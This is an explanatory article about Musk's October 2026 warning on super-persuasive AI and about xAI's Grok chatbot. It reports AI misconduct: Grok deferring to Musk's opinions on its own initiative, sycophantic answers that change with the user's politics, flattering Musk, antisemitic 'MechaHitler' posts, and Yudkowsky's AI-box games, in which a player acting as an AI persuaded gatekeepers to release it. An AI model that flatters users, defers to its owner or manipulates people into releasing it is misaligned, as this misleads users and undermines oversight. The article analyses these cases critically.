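# Elon Musk's October 2026 warning about super-persuasive AI and xAI's Grok products

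## The post of 18 October 2026 and the company behind Grok

In October 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, wrote on the social network X that very persuasive AI systems would overwhelm a great many people, and that he might be one of them. Musk also controls xAI, the company that makes Grok. Grok is both a family of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and the chatbot xAI builds on those models. People use the chatbot in its own app and inside X. xAI has deliberately given the chatbot a personality, and also offers animated characters, called companions, for ongoing and sometimes romantic relationships with users.

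Musk was warning about persuasive AI while running a company that makes chatbots, which critics see as a contradiction. Whether they are right depends partly on what he meant, which is hard to tell from the post.

### The wording and the hour

"So many people are going to get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences," Musk wrote, "and I might be one of them." That is the entire post. *Elon Musk says many people are going to get one-shotted* (Mark, 2026) appeared on Investment Watch Blog, an aggregator that would otherwise be a weak source, but its wording of the post is reliable because it used X's own embed code.

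X's display code and EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) date the post 19 October, while another record shows late on 18 October. Both dates are correct, depending on the time zone. Every post on X has an identification number that includes the time of posting. Dividing that number by 2 to the power of 22 and dropping the remainder gives the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. By this calculation, Musk posted at 06:35 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on Monday 19 October. In California it was 11:35 p.m. on Sunday the 18th, but from Denver eastward it was already the 19th, including in Texas, where it was 1:35 a.m.

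View counts on X keep rising after a post is published, so press coverage is a steadier measure of its reach. The Moscow business daily Kommersant published a story a little over three hours after the post, and EconoTimes followed about two hours later. Coverage was still appearing the next day. Some of it misreported the message. The headline of Kommersant's story, *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026), translates roughly as "Elon Musk allowed that AI's abilities will surpass the intellect of most people", and the summary adds that he did not rule out a neural network replacing him. Neither mentions persuasion, the one ability Musk had named. Kommersant evidently missed the slang in translation and turned a warning about influence into a more familiar one about intelligence and jobs.

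A different slip appeared in English. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) correctly noted that he had offered no evidence, but the summary beneath it can be read as saying Musk acknowledged that nobody has demonstrated such a capability. He made only a prediction in the post and did not acknowledge this.

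EconoTimes was the most careful about what the post left out, noting that Musk did not define "one-shotted", gave no example of anyone experiencing it, and did not explicitly identify the "super intelligences" as AI. The last point is accurate, though it is hard to see what else he could have meant. For judging the warning, it matters more that Musk gave no date or mechanism, did not say who would build these systems or what they would persuade people to do, and did not mention Grok, xAI or any other product. He expressed more confidence about others than about himself, writing that many people "are going to" succumb but that he "might".

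### "One-shotted" and "super intelligences"

"One-shot" comes from video games, where it means to defeat an opponent with a single blow, leaving no chance to recover. The definition that Mark found by searching for the term has the same sense. Applied to a person and an AI system, it means that the system wins the person over or overwhelms them almost at once. The term does not fit a slow change of mind over months of conversation very well, although slang is loose and Musk may not have intended the distinction.

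Programmers also use the word in another sense, saying that a model "one-shotted" a task when it produced working code at the first attempt. Musk's sentence is about people rather than tasks, so the gaming sense clearly applies.

"Super intelligences" is harder to interpret, because the term had acquired a second meaning only weeks earlier. In AI research, superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. President Trump then began using the term for AI in general. In a September speech to the UN General Assembly, he called "super" the "much more accurate term" and promised that US government documents would change accordingly, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). An executive order at the end of that month directed federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI in official correspondence,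 websites and reports, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026). Trump objected that the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake".

Musk adopted the new term early. He was at the White House on 29 September, when Trump met technology executives there, and on 4 October he posted "No more AI" and wrote that SI was better. When a user asked whether his AI company, by then called SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, he replied, "Yes, we will make that change." Accounts differ on how widely others used the term. TechSpot found few users apart from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the agencies that were required to use it. A few days later, the headline of Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) suggested wider use.

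By 19 October, readers could take the post in two ways. If "super intelligence" has its research meaning, Musk was making a prediction about machines well beyond human ability. The administration uses the term for any AI system, including Grok, and under that definition the warning covers products that Musk's company already sells.

The second reading has some support. Musk wrote "super intelligences" as two words, as the administration does, and he had announced two weeks earlier that he was done with the term "AI". But his other remarks from the period suggest otherwise. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported on 5 October that he had described spreading superintelligence beyond Earth as a possible form of human success, a description that doesn't fit chatbots well. According to the headline of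 Mark (2026), in *Elon Musk*, he also declared on 22 November that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". A single aggregator's headline is thin evidence, but if he did think superintelligence arrived in November, he was probably not using the word in October for every chatbot on the market.

The research sense is therefore more likely, which makes the post weak evidence of what Musk thinks today's Grok can do to people. The warning could still apply to Grok, since xAI is trying to build more capable systems and Musk did not exempt his own.

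### The Grok Bot announcement of the same day

xAI was promoting a product at the time. Grok Bot is its assistant for tasks that take many steps, and on 19 October the product's official X account announced that iPhone owners could start it with the Action Button, a programmable button on the side of recent models. "Grok Bot is now one step closer," the announcement began, and it went on: "Set it as your iPhone's Action Button and press it to talk with Bot." Blake (2026), in *Grok Bot Now Works With the iPhone Action Button*, described the 13-second video that came with it. In the video a press of the button opens what looks like a phone call, with a running timer, a mute button and a red button to hang up. The app is free to download but requires a paid plan, which in Canada started at 34.99 Canadian dollars a month.

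Blake also links to a post from the Grok Bot account, apparently the product announcement. The timestamp in the post's ID number is 18:40 UTC, twelve hours after Musk's warning and 23 minutes before Blake's article was published. In California, the warning came late on Sunday night and the post late on Monday morning. Musk also urged people to "hire" Grok Bot at about this time, but his exact wording and the hour are uncertain, so the Grok Bot account's post is firmer evidence for any argument about timing.

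The coincidence probably means little, because Grok news was coming out every few days. xAI launched a new voice model on 14 October. A larger Grok Bot update followed on Friday the 16th, with email support and faster voice calls, and by the 24th there was news of wider access to phone apps. Almost any day Musk chose for a remark about AI would have been close to a product announcement. Nothing in the sequence suggests that he timed the warning to sell the assistant, or that xAI timed the promotion to follow the warning. The dates show only that xAI continued its ordinary marketing of Grok, a product that people talk to, despite his misgivings about persuasive AI.

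### What xAI is now

Musk founded xAI in 2023. He had earlier co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left after conflicts with its leadership. In a public audio talk in July 2023, he said xAI aimed to build a "good AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as smart as a human) with the purpose of "just trying to understand the universe". Fortune (2023) reported that he expected xAI to rival OpenAI in reaching superintelligence, the technology he warned in 2026 might overwhelm him.

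xAI is no longer a separate company. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and in early July its X account announced the new name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. The further change to SpaceXSI has been less orderly. When Musk agreed to it on 4 October he gave no timetable, and neither the company's website nor its X account changed straight away. Two weeks later some journalists were already writing SpaceXSI, Blake among them. All three names refer to the same business, and "xAI" is the simplest of them.

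xAI's Grok range consists of numbered versions of Grok itself, the voice model Grok Voice, Grok Bot and the companions. Grok 4.6, released on 12 August (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*), scored 61 on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Grok Voice 3.0, released on 14 October, took first place on the same firm's speech index, according to Levytam (2026) in *Grok Voice 3.0 Launches With Improved Call Handling and Sub-Second Latency*. Outside developers can use it for 8 US cents a minute. xAI released Grok Bot on 11 August jointly with Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools (Hall, 2026, *Grok Bot is an all-new iPhone and Mac app*). EconoTimes' *Grok Bot Extends Mobile App Access to iOS and Android Users* (2026) explains that Grok and Grok Bot also run in Tesla cars, where drivers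 can ask the bot aloud to order coffee or book a table.

### Musk's role and his control over the product

Musk's formal authority over Grok comes from his position as chief executive of SpaceX, of which xAI is now a unit. Musk consolidated xAI into the company himself, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. In practice he also behaves like the head of the product. He settled the change of name in a reply to a stranger on X, and on 7 October he personally announced that Grok Bot would use outside models, among them Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, quotes his principle as "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". Part of what a Grok Bot user receives may therefore come from a competitor's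 model, so the assistant's behaviour is not always evidence about Grok.

He has been just as direct about xAI's failings. In March 2026 he wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, completed in mid-August, was part of this rebuilding. At around the same time, Musk held his first meeting with Cursor's whole staff and told them that xAI had "fallen behind" and that Grok badly needed to catch up, according to a report by the technology publication The Information, summarised in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026).

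Musk clearly has the power to change Grok, and he uses it in public and often at short notice. If he thought a feature of Grok was dangerously persuasive, no one at xAI could easily stop him from removing it. This doesn't prove that he decides in detail how Grok talks to people, because he may choose suppliers and names but leave the chatbot's character to his staff.

According to Pearl, Musk also told the Cursor staff at the August meeting that AI models were sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. This is the closest thing on record to an explanation of why he builds what he fears. The account is second-hand and rests on five anonymous insiders, so the wording may not be exact. If it is broadly right, Musk already believed two months before his post that powerful AI would escape human control,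 and he took that as a reason to speed up.

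## What "one-shotted" could mean: changed beliefs, emotional attachment or delusion

Musk did not explain what would happen to people "one-shotted" by super-persuasive AI. They might change their beliefs, form an emotional attachment or become delusional. Each could happen without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the rest, so readers have to decide which he meant before they can assess the warning.

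### Three separate predictions

If Musk meant changed beliefs, his claim is that AI systems will give people reasons, or what look like reasons, and that people will accept them and change their minds. Teachers, lawyers and advertisers already do this, so the prediction is alarming only if AI achieves super-persuasion, a hypothetical ability to change what people believe or do far more reliably than the best human persuaders can.

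Researchers could test the claim by having some people talk to the AI and others to an expert human persuader about questions on which they already held firm views, then asking everyone about those questions again a month later. The claim would gain support if the AI changed many more minds than the expert did and the changes lasted, even among people who knew it was trying to persuade them. It would be weaker if the AI did no better than the expert, or succeeded only on questions that people cared little about. The word "one-shotted" would fit only if the change also came within a conversation or two.

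"One-shotted" could also mean emotional attachment, in which AI changes what people feel and want without needing to argue for anything, and their factual beliefs may stay the same. Attached users keep returning to the system, feel distress when they lose it, and give up things they value, such as sleep or friends, to use it more. Long hours of use are poor evidence of attachment, because people also spend long hours on things they simply enjoy. Better evidence would be users who try to cut down and fail, or who end up with an artificial partner without having wanted one. "So many people" would be an exaggeration if most users drifted away once the novelty wore off, or if only people already looking for company became attached.

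A delusion is a false belief that someone holds with great conviction, that others of the same background do not share, and that survives evidence which would normally change a person's mind. Unlike someone who has merely been persuaded of something false, a deluded person explains away corrections. Someone whom a chatbot has misled about a train time, for example, is not deluded if they accept the correct time at the station.

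Delusions connected with chatbots are informally called "AI psychosis". According to a paper in JMIR Mental Health, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), this is a working term, not a diagnosis, for cases in which intensive chatbot use triggers or intensifies psychotic experiences. If people with no history of mental illness became deluded after heavy use and recovered when they stopped, that would suggest that chatbots can cause psychosis rather than only intensify it. If nearly all the patients were already falling ill, the chatbot may have supplied only the theme of the delusion, as radio and television did for earlier patients.

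Real cases can mix these effects. The Decoder reports that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man from New Jersey became obsessed with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger. He set out to meet it at an address the chatbot had made up, fell on the way and later died of his injuries. He was attached to the persona, but he also seems to have believed it was someone he could visit, a mistake that his impairment may explain better than any special power of the chatbot.

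### Cases that test the distinctions

A man might turn down overtime because he thinks that entering a higher tax bracket will reduce his total pay, then drop this years-old belief within a minute when a chatbot explains that the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. He fits the gaming definition well, since the chatbot won him over at once and he had no reply. But the argument was sound, so he was right to accept it quickly, and it did him no harm.

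The speed and size of a change of mind therefore do not show whether the persuasion was harmful. A better test is whether the same system could have talked him into the opposite. If a fluent defence of the tax myth would have worked equally well on someone who knew better, then the truth of the explanation did little to convince him, and he reached a correct belief by luck. A persuader is more dangerous the less its success depends on being right. Experimenters can measure this by having one model argue for both true and false claims and comparing how many people it convinces of each.

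Even then, people may disagree about which uses are acceptable. Dawn Bloxwich, who works on responsible development at Google DeepMind, gives the example of persuading people to change bad habits or eat better. In remarks published in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, she suggests that the proper influence of AI depends partly on what kind of society people want. People may welcome persuasion towards a healthy diet, but a system that could reliably change what they eat could presumably also change how they vote.

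A woman might use a companion app, know that a language model generates every word, and love the companion anyway. Nobody has argued her into anything, and she has no false belief about what the companion is, so if "one-shotted" applies to her at all, it is because of her attachment. Reminding her that the companion is artificial would achieve nothing. Whether the relationship harms her depends on whether she still sees her friends, whether she could stop, and whether she would want to continue after thinking it over calmly. For some users, the answers would be reassuring, and it would be condescending to call them victims.

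Her case is less clear if she also believes the companion loves her back. She has little evidence for this apart from what the companion writes, and her attachment gives her a reason not to examine it closely. Attachment may make people more willing to accept claims they would question from a stranger.

An engineer might ask a model to fix a bug, find its explanation plausible and accept the change without testing it. The model may have one-shotted the bug in the programmers' sense, but it is less clear that it has one-shotted the engineer. He has been persuaded in an ordinary way, because he believes the fix works only because the explanation sounded right. He is not deluded so long as he drops that belief when the program crashes.

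He is also not good evidence for super-persuasion. If the model's last fifty fixes worked, he had reason to trust the next one, and a mediocre explanation would have satisfied him. A system that is usually right can spread its occasional errors without being persuasive, because people have stopped checking. A contest between AI and human persuaders would not detect this risk unless the participants had already relied on the AI for some time.

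### Where the idea of super-persuasion comes from

The strong form of the idea dates back to at least 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who hoped to keep a superintelligence sealed in a computer, where its makers would communicate with it only by text. Yudkowsky replied that a mind faster and better than a human one could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". When his opponents insisted that they could always refuse to let it out, he offered to play the AI.

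In this game, which he called the AI-box experiment, a "gatekeeper" talks to a person playing an AI in a private chat for at least two hours and decides whether to release the AI. The player may use any argument, honest or not, but may not offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into accidentally typing that the AI is released. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking. In March 2002, Yudkowsky promised to pay Nathan Russell $10 if he failed to persuade him, and that July he promised David McFadzean $20 on the same terms. Both let him out. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the next two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

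Yudkowsky won three of five games, which is striking because his opponent only had to keep typing "no" to win. But he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and his rules make them hard to use. The players keep the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether he out-argued the gatekeepers, frightened them or played on their sympathy. A gatekeeper could release the AI because of a new belief, a feeling or plain confusion, and the result doesn't show which. Releasing a pretend AI also endangers nobody, which must make gatekeepers more willing to do it.

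The games do show that at least two people who could not imagine what would persuade them went on to do what they had ruled out. Yudkowsky explains that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, their brains just haven't found one yet. If he is right, people's confidence that they can resist persuasion is weak evidence that they can, and Musk was sensible to include himself among the possible victims.

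Yudkowsky treats the power to persuade as a result of being far more intelligent than a human. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote on X on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes" (the University of Birmingham reproduces the post). If Altman is right, people who wait for superintelligence before worrying about persuasion will start too late. Musk's phrase "super persuasive super intelligences" is closer to Yudkowsky's view because it links the two abilities.

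The Decoder argued at the end of 2025 that events had proved Altman right. It cited persuasion experiments, but most of its cases concerned attachment and delusion, including that of a 26-year-old woman who believed her dead brother was speaking to her through a chatbot. These cases are serious, but they do little to support a prediction about persuasion. The article quotes the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who warns that chatbots act as "confirmers of false beliefs". A chatbot can confirm what a user already believes without out-arguing them or having any superhuman ability.

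Altman treats chatbot psychosis and subtle persuasion as separate problems. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded with the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025, he described chatbot psychosis as a very small but not negligible problem. He suggested that it affected perhaps a few hundredths of one per cent of people and that OpenAI could deal with it. He worried more about a single model that talks to the whole world, learns from those conversations and "just subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it.

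Cowen was less worried, saying that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade". His experience is a reasonable objection to the idea that AI will win people over in one conversation. It is a weaker objection to Altman's scenario, in which everyone talks alone with the same system for years, so people have nobody around them who holds a different view. But that slow drift would not be one-shotting, and researchers would have to follow whole populations over time to detect it.

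### What Musk has said about AI and the mind

Musk had used the same slang before his October 2026 post. On 21 August 2025 he wrote that "AI is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system", as the technology news site Futurism reported, but predicted that it would still raise the birth rate. That month he also shared images of Ani, one of xAI's animated companions, with comments such as "nice".

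"Limbic system" is a loose name for several connected structures deep in the brain, and neuroscientists disagree about which ones belong to it. It usually includes the amygdala, which helps people respond to threats and rewards, the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, and the hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger, sex drive and hormones. Emotion depends on these structures but also on regions outside the limbic system, including parts of the cortex that people use for judgement and planning. Futurism gives the popular account, which describes the limbic system as the part of the brain responsible for emotions.

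Musk has since written of "hacking" this system. Put literally, the claim is that AI will find words, voices and images that arouse strong feelings in most people more reliably than human artists or lovers can, whether or not those people want it to. The metaphor is imperfect. A computer hacker gets in by an unauthorised route and makes the machine run the hacker's instructions, but a chatbot or a video has no such route into the brain. It affects a person's emotions as a friend's voice or a sad film does, through the eyes and ears and with the help of what the person remembers and believes. The metaphor also suggests that the victim has no say, which a sceptic would dispute.

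His remarks about psychosis are harder to interpret. On 10 October 2026, a little over a week before the warning, he told an interviewer at the X Takeover event that he had "a little bit of cyber psychosis", then said, "Maybe a lot actually." He said he had had about half a dozen episodes of "AI or SI psychosis" that year. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Says He's Been Struggling With AI Psychosis*, points out that the term can mean delusions that chatbots cause or worsen, but that people also use it jokingly to mock technology executives who believe every claim about AI, and some of those executives have adopted it with pride.

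Musk's circle was clearly familiar with the joke about "AI psychosis". The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailianshe) collected examples in *马斯克自曝：过去一年经历了6次“AI精神病”* (2026), roughly "Musk reveals he had 'AI psychosis' six times in the past year". In March, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, joked that he and a third of the chief executives he knew had cyber psychosis. In April, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed three states, "AI Euphoria", "AI Psychosis" and "AI Psychosis Psychosis", and Musk replied that he agreed. In May, guests at a party chanted "AI psychosis" after a count of three.

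People sometimes make the joke about beliefs that matter. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said that some AI researchers had taken up smoking because they expected AI to cure cancer. If the story is true, they are risking their health on a prediction. They did not need a chatbot to persuade them, and they may be able to follow the evidence on other subjects, so this looks more like overconfidence than psychosis.

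The only detail Musk gave about his own episodes concerned AI-generated music, which he praised at the same event. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk admits he might be suffering from AI-delusions* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Wow, AI can do good taste? That's pretty wild." The A.V. Club presents the music as a change of subject, while Cailianshe and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says He Has Had 'Cyber Psychosis' Half a Dozen Times* (2026) take it as his explanation of the psychosis. The second reading is more natural, since he was describing a moment of disbelief at what AI could do. On that reading he was not reporting delusions, because the belief that AI can make tasteful music is a judgement about art that plenty of mentally healthy people would share.

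He repeated the remark on the podcast of the American commentator Tim Pool, again putting the number at about six that year. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported this on 7 December in *Маск рассказал, что пережил "киберпсихоз" от ИИ* (2026), or "Musk said he had experienced 'cyberpsychosis' from AI". The earlier remark was about art, but this one followed a suggestion that AI could make educated people feel that their achievements had lost their value and their lives had been wasted, because others would have the same resources without the effort. Here "psychosis" seems to mean a disorienting doubt about what human work is worth, which a person could feel just from reading about AI, without ever talking to a chatbot.

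Musk therefore appears to use "psychosis" to mean astonishment or disorientation, and his wording in the October warning fits this. He would hardly have written that he "might" be among the victims if he thought his half-dozen episodes were the same as being one-shotted. So his psychosis remarks are only weak evidence that he was warning about delusion. They are also not enough to diagnose Musk or to rule out a diagnosis.

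Musk mentioned the limbic system again on 18 November, a month after the warning. "Super intelligence will hack your limbic system," he wrote in reply to a video of Claudia, an AI-generated performer who sings about being artificial. *Elon Musk Short Circuits After Grimes Calls Out His Obsession* (Landymore, 2026) describes the argument that followed. The musician Grimes, Musk's former partner, objected that "the fixation on fake women feels like cope" and that it reduced Claudia, whom she considered an alien kind of creature, to a sex slave. Musk told her to "Take the White Pill" and linked to Claudia's song "WHITEPILL". He did not explain or defend his prediction.

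Claudia's video is still a useful clue to what Musk meant. If he saw it as a small preview of what superintelligence will do, he was thinking of beauty and desire. The video makes no argument, and it doesn't deceive viewers about what she is, since the act is about her being artificial.

The word "persuasive" in the October post is the best evidence for the other reading, since it most naturally suggests changing minds by argument. But people also speak of a persuasive smile, and super-persuasion includes changing what people do as well as what they believe. Musk had used "one-shot" with the limbic system as its target in 2025, and a month after the warning he named the same target for superintelligence. None of his remarks from this period about AI and the mind describes an AI winning an argument. Emotional attachment can also happen fast enough to fit the term, because infatuation can be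 much quicker than a change of political opinion.

Musk therefore most likely meant that AI will capture people's emotions and desires, and that their beliefs and actions will follow. This is uncertain because his post was brief and written in slang, and he may not have separated the possibilities himself. If this reading is right, his warning applies much more to xAI's companions than to the assistant that orders coffee from a Tesla.

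## How Grok's character is made and where people meet it

A chatbot's persona is the stable character, tone and opinions that its developer trains or instructs it to show. Grok's persona is joking and sceptical, especially of the media. xAI builds it in stages, some of which take months to change and others minutes, and this difference helps explain how Grok has gone wrong.

### From training data to a reply

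Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The model learns grammar, facts and how to imitate almost any kind of writer, but it doesn't yet behave like an assistant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks such a model for the capital of France and it continues with a question about the capital of Germany. Training on different text would change the model's knowledge and habits, but repeating this stage takes months and is expensive.

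The developer then fine-tunes the model, first by showing it questions paired with good answers. In published experiments, as few as 1,000 pairs taught a model to answer instead of continuing the text. Next, people rank several answers to the same question from best to worst. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings, and adjusts the first model until its answers score highly. Much of a chatbot's character comes from this step. If the rankers prefer a blunt joke to a careful paragraph, the model will joke more, even on subjects the rankings didn't cover. People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users instead of saying what is accurate.

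In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls deliberately shaping a model's character "character training" and notes that academics have written little about it, although the leading laboratories depend on it. When xAI released Grok 4.1, it said it had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to improve the model's style and personality. A joke has no correct answer to check against, so xAI had other AI models grade the replies. The instructions it gave those graders would reveal a lot about the character it wanted, but they are part of training and would not appear in a system prompt.

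A developer can change a chatbot's opinions without building a new model by repeating fine-tuning for each release, which typically takes weeks. An employee can edit the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's first message, in minutes. The model processes this prompt afresh in every conversation, so everyone who uses the product then gets the new version. A prompt can easily change a chatbot's tone or tell it what to say on a subject, but it is less reliable when it conflicts with habits from training.

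The last influence is whatever the model retrieves before replying. When someone tags @grok under a post on X, xAI's software gives the model its instructions and the conversation so far, and the model can also search X and the web. The search results become part of the text it bases its reply on, so a post that a stranger wrote a minute ago can affect the answer without any action by xAI. Developers may also add filters that block a question or alter an answer. Timoneda points out that outsiders usually can't tell which of these steps produced a particular reply.

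### The prompts xAI publishes

Since May 2025, xAI has published system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The early @grok prompt described the bot as "extremely skeptical", according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes a later version that lets the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. In the July 2025 prompt for Grok 4, xAI told the model to search for sources from all sides of a controversy, to assume that subjective views in the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported by evidence.

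These instructions reveal more than most companies disclose. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The instructions also show that a prompt can include a call for neutrality and still bias the model in one direction. A model told to assume that media opinion is biased, but not warned about opinion on X, may give newspapers too little weight.

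The published prompts do not include the training data, the rules for grading answers, or the material the model retrieved for a given reply. xAI says they cover the chat assistant and the @grok bot, so they may not cover voice, and the animated companions have their own characters. The published text may also differ from the text in use. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand and urged the company to publish each change automatically. The need for this became clear that month, when xAI blamed a failure on a sentence the public had never seen.

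### Four failures in 2025

The first failure began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone changed the @grok bot's prompt to direct its answers on a political topic. The bot then brought up a "white genocide" in South Africa, which has not happened, in replies to unrelated posts. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and, as Neowin reported, admitted that someone had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person. It began publishing its prompts and promised stricter controls on who could edit them.

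xAI's account fits the behaviour. The replies started suddenly and had little to do with the questions, which is what one would expect from a new instruction rather than from a newly trained opinion. The explanation also wasn't new. Igor Babuschkin of xAI had earlier defended the company over another prompt change by saying that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". So at least twice, one person had been able to change what Grok told the public, without approval.

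In early July the bot posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The model involved was Grok 3, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code, which it said it had removed before reorganising the whole system. It also quoted an instruction describing the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reported that this wording appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Publishing the prompts, the remedy xAI had adopted in May, therefore gave outsiders no chance to spot the instruction it blamed in July.

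The instruction alone doesn't fully explain the posts, because most people who enjoy offending the politically correct don't praise Hitler. The model must have learned from its training text how such a persona might talk. The prompt made that way of talking more likely, which shows that a short instruction can have effects far beyond what its author intended.

The third failure came with the release of Grok 4 and didn't depend on a prompt change. When users asked the model what it thought about an issue, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that because xAI had made it, it should find out what the company or Musk believed and agree with them. On 15 July, Willison (2025) recorded the fix, a new line in the prompt saying that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk,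 xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

If xAI's explanation is right, the model inferred that it should defer to Musk without being told to. That might be more worrying than an order, since there was no instruction to delete. The new prompt line works only where it is present and the model follows it. It doesn't remove the tendency, so developers who use Grok 4 with their own prompts might still encounter it.

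When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's disaster and answered "MechaHitler". xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked".

The fourth, more comic failure came on a Thursday in November 2025, when Grok told users that it would have picked Musk ahead of the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 American football draft, that Musk would beat Mike Tyson in a fight, and that he was fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James. It also ranked him as the best human being in the world. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human* reports that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions written to provoke bad answers. Someone deleted at least one of the replies, and Grok's later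 answers were slightly more modest, placing Musk's intelligence among the top ten minds in history. Musk did not identify a change that had caused the praise or announce a specific fix.

His explanation may account for some replies, since leading questions do produce silly answers. But asking whether Musk or James is fitter is hardly an attack. It would have been better to test Grok with the same questions but another billionaire's name in place of Musk's. If Grok had praised that person as warmly, the fault would have been ordinary flattery, but if it had praised only Musk, the cause would more likely have been its training, its instructions or what it retrieved about him. Without that test the cause remains unknown, and xAI explained this failure less than the other three.

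### "Maximally truth-seeking"

Two days before the praise began, Musk had called Grok "maximally truth-seeking". He used the phrase again in July 2026, when xAI released Grok 4.5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The phrase implies some things that researchers can test, though it isn't a technical term. For example, Grok's factual claims should be accurate and shouldn't depend on who is asking.

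*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), the largest study of Grok's accuracy, covers 1.67 million requests on X for fact-checks by Grok or a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. For a sample of 100 posts, the researchers compared the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. On this evidence, Grok was a useful but mediocre fact-checker, and no more accurate than Perplexity.

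They also found that Grok models did better through the API, the connection that outside programmers use, where the models agreed with fact-checkers about as much as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. So xAI's models were capable of better answers than the bot gave. The bot's weakness may have come from its prompt, the posts around each question or a difference in model version. xAI has some control over all of these.

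In July 2026, Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, including Grok 4.3, to test whether their answers depend on the user. The imaginary users differed only in the political views they revealed in small talk. Each then asked a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models scored the replies, and a human coder checked a sample.

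Grok declined to take a position on abortion in 85% of its replies. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), the replies that did take a position averaged 4.05 for strongly liberal users and 0.07 for strongly conservative ones. Grok tended to agree with the conservatives but offered the liberals something like a compromise. These averages are evidence of a slant but not of error, since they rest on only 122 replies and abortion has no agreed answer.

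Climate change is a fairer test of truth-seeking. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. Between 22% and 31% of its replies to sceptics sided with them outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. The other five systems averaged above 9.4 when they answered the strongest sceptics, though Google's Gemma often declined to answer. The facts about the climate don't depend on who is asking, so this result is hard to reconcile with Musk's description. In Grok's favour, it moved back towards the consensus each time the user pressed it, and it condemned Nazism to every user, including sympathisers.

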